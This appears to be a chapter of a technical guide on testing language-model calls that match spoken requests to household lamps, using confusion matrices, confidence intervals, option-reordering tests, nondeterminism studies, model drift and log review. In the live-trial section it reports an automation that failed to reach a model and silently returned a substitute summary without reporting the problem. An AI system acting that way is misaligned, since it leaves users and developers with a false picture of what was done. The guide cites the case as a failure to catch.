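The separate scores are more useful, because they show that the program handles ambiguous and impossible requests badly. A table of right answers against returned answers, known as a confusion matrix, shows which options the model mixes up. This one covers the 170 phrases that don't fit several lights:

| Right answer | Floor lamp | Ceiling light | Desk lamp | Hall light | `none` |
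|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor lamp | **41** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ceiling light | 0 | **35** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Desk lamp | 0 | 0 | **30** | 0 | 0 |
| Hall light | 0 | 0 | 0 | **27** | 3 |
| `none` | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | **21** |

The desk lamp's row shows that the model recognized every request for it, but its column shows nine requests wrongly matched to it, seven of them for lamps that don't exist. Either the definition of `study_desk_lamp` should be clearer about which lamp it covers, or the definition of `none` needs work, probably. The hall light has the opposite problem. The model never confuses it with another light but misses it three times, perhaps because its definition still doesn't mention "the lantern".

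Some of the 16 errors in this table do more harm than others. With the penalties used earlier, turning on a wrong light is 5 points and wrongly refusing is 3, so the 12 wrong lights and four wrong refusals add up to 72 points. A new prompt that made 20 errors, with four wrong lights and 16 wrong refusals, would total 68 points, so it would be slightly better despite its lower accuracy.

### What a sample can prove

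A model that gets 95 of 100 phrases right doesn't necessarily have a true accuracy of 95%. A common way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval, where p is the measured share, n is the number of phrases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

```
middle     = ( p + z²/2n ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
half-width = z / ( 1 + z²/n ) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

p = 0.95, n = 100:   0.933 ± 0.045, or about 0.89 to 0.98
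```

The interval is wider for small groups. For the 30 phrases that fit no light, 21 correct answers give an interval of 0.52 to 0.83.

A matching call that makes no errors in a test can still have a nonzero error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n phrases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for e gives the highest error rate that is still plausible, which is about 1% for 300 phrases. Tang and Zheng mention a study in which Jev and the models it competed with all got 63 of 63 checks right. Each could still have had an error rate of up to 4.6%, so the result doesn't show that they were equally good.

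To compare two versions of a call, the developer should run both on the same phrases and look at those that only one gets right. On the 116 device requests by Kasnesis and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 was right five times when the local model Gemma4 26B was wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two models were equally good, the probability that all five differences would favor the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The test needs more requests on which the models can differ, so repeating the same 116 wouldn't help.

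### How errors build up

A program that makes many calls needs much better accuracy per call than one that makes a single call. If an agent makes 20 independent calls and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 95% per call, the chance drops to 36%.

The product of the individual accuracies is only a rough guide because errors are often not independent. If a definition doesn't mention the sofa, every phrase about the sofa may fail. A change by the provider can affect all calls on the same day, and an early wrong answer can change the input to the next call.

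*Humanity's First Exam* shows how far it can be off. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains four versions of a task, with different names or objects, for example. Every model answered each question six times. If c of the n answers to a question were right, the probability that k answers drawn from them are all right is

```
C(c, k) / C(n, k)          C(n, k) = number of ways to choose k items from n

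five of six right, k = 4:   C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5 / 15 = 0.33
```

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, four of those runs picked at random have only a one in three chance of all being right. Multiplying the probabilities for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 86% of the families. Small differences between models on a single try became large when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try and 63.0% on all 16, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% and 92.4%.

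If errors were independent, the five best models would have averaged only about 60% on the stricter measure. They did better because wrong answers clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. But failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the other versions in the family. For the lights, sending 20 different descriptions of the floor lamp would therefore find more faults than sending "the lamp by the sofa" 20 times.

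Different models also tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. Shared failures like these also limit how much escalating to a second model can help.

These figures don't predict the error rate of a matching call. The test includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On families without images, the nine best models still ranged from 83% to 97% on the stricter measure.

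The best test for a program with many steps is to run the whole task many times, such as 50 complete evening routines, and count how many runs finish without an error.

### Changing the request on purpose

A test with fixed phrases can't show why an answer was right. The model may have used the definition, the option's name or its place on the list. To find out, the developer can change one part of the request at a time. Some changes should leave the answer as it was:

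| Change | What a different answer shows |
|---|---|
| Repeat the identical request | the model or the service varies by itself |
| Rename the options, as in the two-call test | the names influence the choice |
| Reorder the options | an option's position influences the choice |
| Paraphrase: "the light next to the couch" | the match depends on particular words |

Other changes should lead to a different answer:

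| Change | Right answer | What an unchanged answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the right light from the list | `none` | the test isn't really removing the option, perhaps because of a stored answer |
| Add a second lamp beside the sofa | ask which one | the model overlooks the new option |
| Replace the phrase with one about another light | the other light | the model isn't using the phrase |

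If the model picks another light when the floor lamp is removed, that is also a failure, because it shows that the model is guessing. The third change comes from Azizi and colleagues, who gave models the input from a different case to check whether they used the input at all.

Both groups of tests are necessary, because a broken call that always returns `hall_light` would pass every test in the first table. A person also has to check the paraphrases, since "the lamp near the sofa" may fit a light that "the lamp by the sofa" doesn't.

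As in the two-call test, identical requests provide the baseline. If 2 of 100 answers change when the program repeats a request and 9 change when it reorders the options, the reordering probably accounts for about 7 of the 9.

In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of option order on 1,700 difficult exam questions. When they reversed the options, a recent version of Jev got 113 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 120 right that it had previously got wrong, so its score rose by only seven questions. They then compared eight different orders with eight identical requests. Of the questions Jev had first answered correctly, it got 27% to 28% wrong at least once when the order changed, compared with about 9% when it didn't.

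Twelve open imitations of Jev lost at most 1.3% of their right answers when a request was repeated with its options in the same order, but between 23% and 64% when the order changed. Repeating a request is therefore a poor substitute for reordering its options. Consistent answers can also be wrong. When Jev gave the same answer to all eight identical requests, it was right only 54% to 55% of the time.

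The questions in this study are much harder than matching a phrase to a lamp, and each had seven chances to go wrong after the first answer. In the banking test described earlier, shuffling 20 options once changed only 3% of Jev's answers.

### Different answers to identical requests

How much the answers to an identical request vary depends on the model and the service. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes a test in which five hosted decision models each received the same 50 requests twice. Four models made the same choice both times for every request, and the fifth did so for 96% of them. The probabilities were less stable. The average change was up to 0.04, depending on the model, and the largest single change was 0.11. An answer with a probability of 0.82 could therefore fall below a threshold of 0.80 on the next call, even if the chosen light stayed the same.

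Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested language models on a task much like a matching call. The models had to decide whether documents for a medical device satisfied a requirement, didn't satisfy it or didn't contain enough information. Suzuki sent 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments (models reached through a particular service), five times on each of two days. At least one label changed across the repeats in 12 of the 14 deployments.

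The number of affected requests on a single day ranged from 0 to 18 of the 70. Gemini 3.8 Flash always gave a request the same label within a day but changed one or two labels overnight, so a test on one day would have missed the variation. Asking for less reasoning made more labels change in seven of the eight deployments where Suzuki tried it.

The same request can get different replies partly because servers process several requests together to save time, and the grouping can slightly change how the arithmetic rounds. Suzuki ran Gemma 4 31B on a private server with software that prevents this, and all 700 replies were identical. With that protection off and eight requests arriving at a time, 5 of the 70 labels varied. Turning the protection on made the run with eight requests at a time 18% slower.

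The documents contained up to 500,000 characters, so the output for a short request about a lamp will probably vary less. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a model call needn't be perfectly repeatable as long as the variation doesn't affect the results the process depends on. For example, the home program can ignore a change from 0.97 to 0.95, but not a change from the floor lamp to the desk lamp.

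### What the first studies tested

Researchers often skip these tests too. Tang and Zheng turned the weaknesses they found in the first 28 papers on typed decision models into a checklist of 14 items. They scored nine of the items for the 27 papers that evaluated a model, leaving out papers to which an item didn't apply or where the text was unclear:

| What the paper reports | Papers |
|---|---|
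| Confidence thresholds fixed in advance or chosen on separate data | 7 of 7 |
| A measurement of calibration | 13 of 17 |
| Individual answers after repeating, reordering or rewording requests | 17 of 26 |
| Intervals or significance tests for the main results | 15 of 27 |
| A comparison with a classifier trained for the task | 7 of 13 |
| A comparison with a cheap pair of text-writing models | 1 of 5 |
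| A comparison with an ordinary model's option probabilities | 5 of 26 |
| Response times with and without stored answers | 3 of 20 |
| A test with different option names | 1 of 27 |

Only the study by Sun and colleagues, which was about the effect of names, changed the option names. The other 26 papers did not, so they could have reported good accuracy for a model that ignored the option definitions. The third row is also less reassuring than it looks, because it counts even papers that repeated each request only once.

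Some of these gaps are probably due to haste. Every developer should also record the exact model version and the test date, which are among the five unscored items.

### A trial on a running system

Testing calls separately can't show how they work together, so Kasnesis and colleagues also sent 46 requests to a running home-automation system at one of their two sites. A person judged each result and counted it as a success only if the requested effect occurred, nothing else changed, and the system's reply contained nothing untrue.

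When Claude Sonnet 5 handled every call, 40 of the 46 requests succeeded. When Claude only planned automations and wrote code, and local models did the rest, 39 succeeded at 28% of the cost. With local models alone, 36 succeeded.

In the offline test, Claude scored 99.1% on device commands and Gemma4 26B scored 94.8%, a gap of about four points. In the live trial, 26 requests asked for direct control of a device, some of them impossible. Claude handled 25 correctly and the local set-up 24. The researchers say that the offline test predicted this result. The difference of one request is 3.8 points, which is as close to the predicted gap as 26 requests allow, but a trial this small is also compatible with no gap or a much larger one.

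The failures are more informative than the scores. Two automations failed because a function in the framework always returned an empty list of measurements, so correct code kept counting zero. Another automation couldn't reach a language model and produced a statistical summary instead, without reporting the problem. Several requests never reached the code-writing call because the framework had a ready-made solution for them, so an offline score for that call matters less than the researchers had assumed.

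Claude also made a mistake it had never made in the offline test of device commands. When asked to turn on the living-room lights whenever the door opened, the all-Claude set-up turned on every light in the house. The other two set-ups replied that there was no door sensor. The all-Claude set-up also treated a request to turn off the lights in two minutes as conversation and did nothing.

Only one person judged the results, and that person knew which set-up was running. Still, a trial of this size takes little time, and a developer should do one before release. An automatic check that only confirmed a command ran wouldn't have caught an automation that ran but did the wrong thing.

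### When the model changes after release

A hosted model can change while the program stays the same. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested models over 13 months by asking them to decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year after the first test, providers had retired two of the four models, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, so a yearly test would come too late for some changes.

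Some model names are meant to point to different versions over time. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites a Gemini name that Google automatically points at its latest stable model. A developer should choose a fixed version where the provider offers one, but the provider will eventually retire it. OpenAI's documentation describes three stages for a model: active, deprecated with a shutdown date, and unavailable. The company gave notice on 2 June 2026 that it would shut down one image model on 1 December. A provider may also send requests for a retired model to its successor. Google routed Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues began their main test, so they left the older model out.

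Even under a dated name, a host can run the same model with less precise numbers to save money, which may change some answers. *Silent Updates* found that only one of seven hosts discloses the number format for each model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) therefore asks whether a dated name still refers to the configuration that somebody evaluated.

After release, the home program can send the same 50 phrases to the model every night and compare the answers with the original ones. If about 1% of answers normally change, four or more changes in one night would happen by chance less than twice in a thousand nights, so the developer should run the full test when that many change.

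### Logs, review and retesting

To investigate a wrong lamp, the developer needs to know exactly what the program sent and received. Each log entry should contain:

```
time and request number
phrase, context, and all options in the order sent
model version in the reply, provider and service used
settings, including the confidence threshold
raw reply and option probabilities
action taken, and any correction by the user
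```

The log should record the service used to reach the model as well as the model's name. In Suzuki's tests, the full replies of Claude Haiku 4.5 varied for 31 of 70 requests through Anthropic's own service but for only 2 through Amazon's. The log should also keep the raw reply, because a new call may return something else. The developer can then rerun the program's code on the stored reply to see whether the model or the code caused the mistake. The log also shows when people are at home, so the program should delete old entries.

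Users report only some of the errors, and in a ticket system they may never see them. A person should therefore review a random sample, including answers with high confidence. It makes sense to check doubtful answers more often, but the developer then has to correct for this. Suppose the program acted on 900 tickets with high confidence and 100 with low confidence, and a reviewer checks 50 of each. The reviewer finds one error in the first group and ten in the second:

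```
estimated errors = 900 × 1/50  +  100 × 10/50  =  18 + 20  =  38
```

The estimated error rate is 3.8%, although 11% of the reviewed tickets were wrong. Nearly half of that figure comes from a single ticket, so the reviewer should check more of the confident answers before relying on the estimate. Every error the reviewer finds can go into the test list.

The matching call needs a new test after any change to the model, the prompt or the options. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that changing the model and the prompt together carries the most risk. A developer who changes them one at a time can tell which change caused a new error. The developer can also send last month's logged requests to the new version and read only the cases where the answers differ.

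A new option can also change what old phrases mean. If the family buys a reading lamp for the armchair, "the tall one" may no longer mean the floor lamp. The developer has to add phrases for the new lamp, recheck the old labels and delete any stored synonyms that have become ambiguous.
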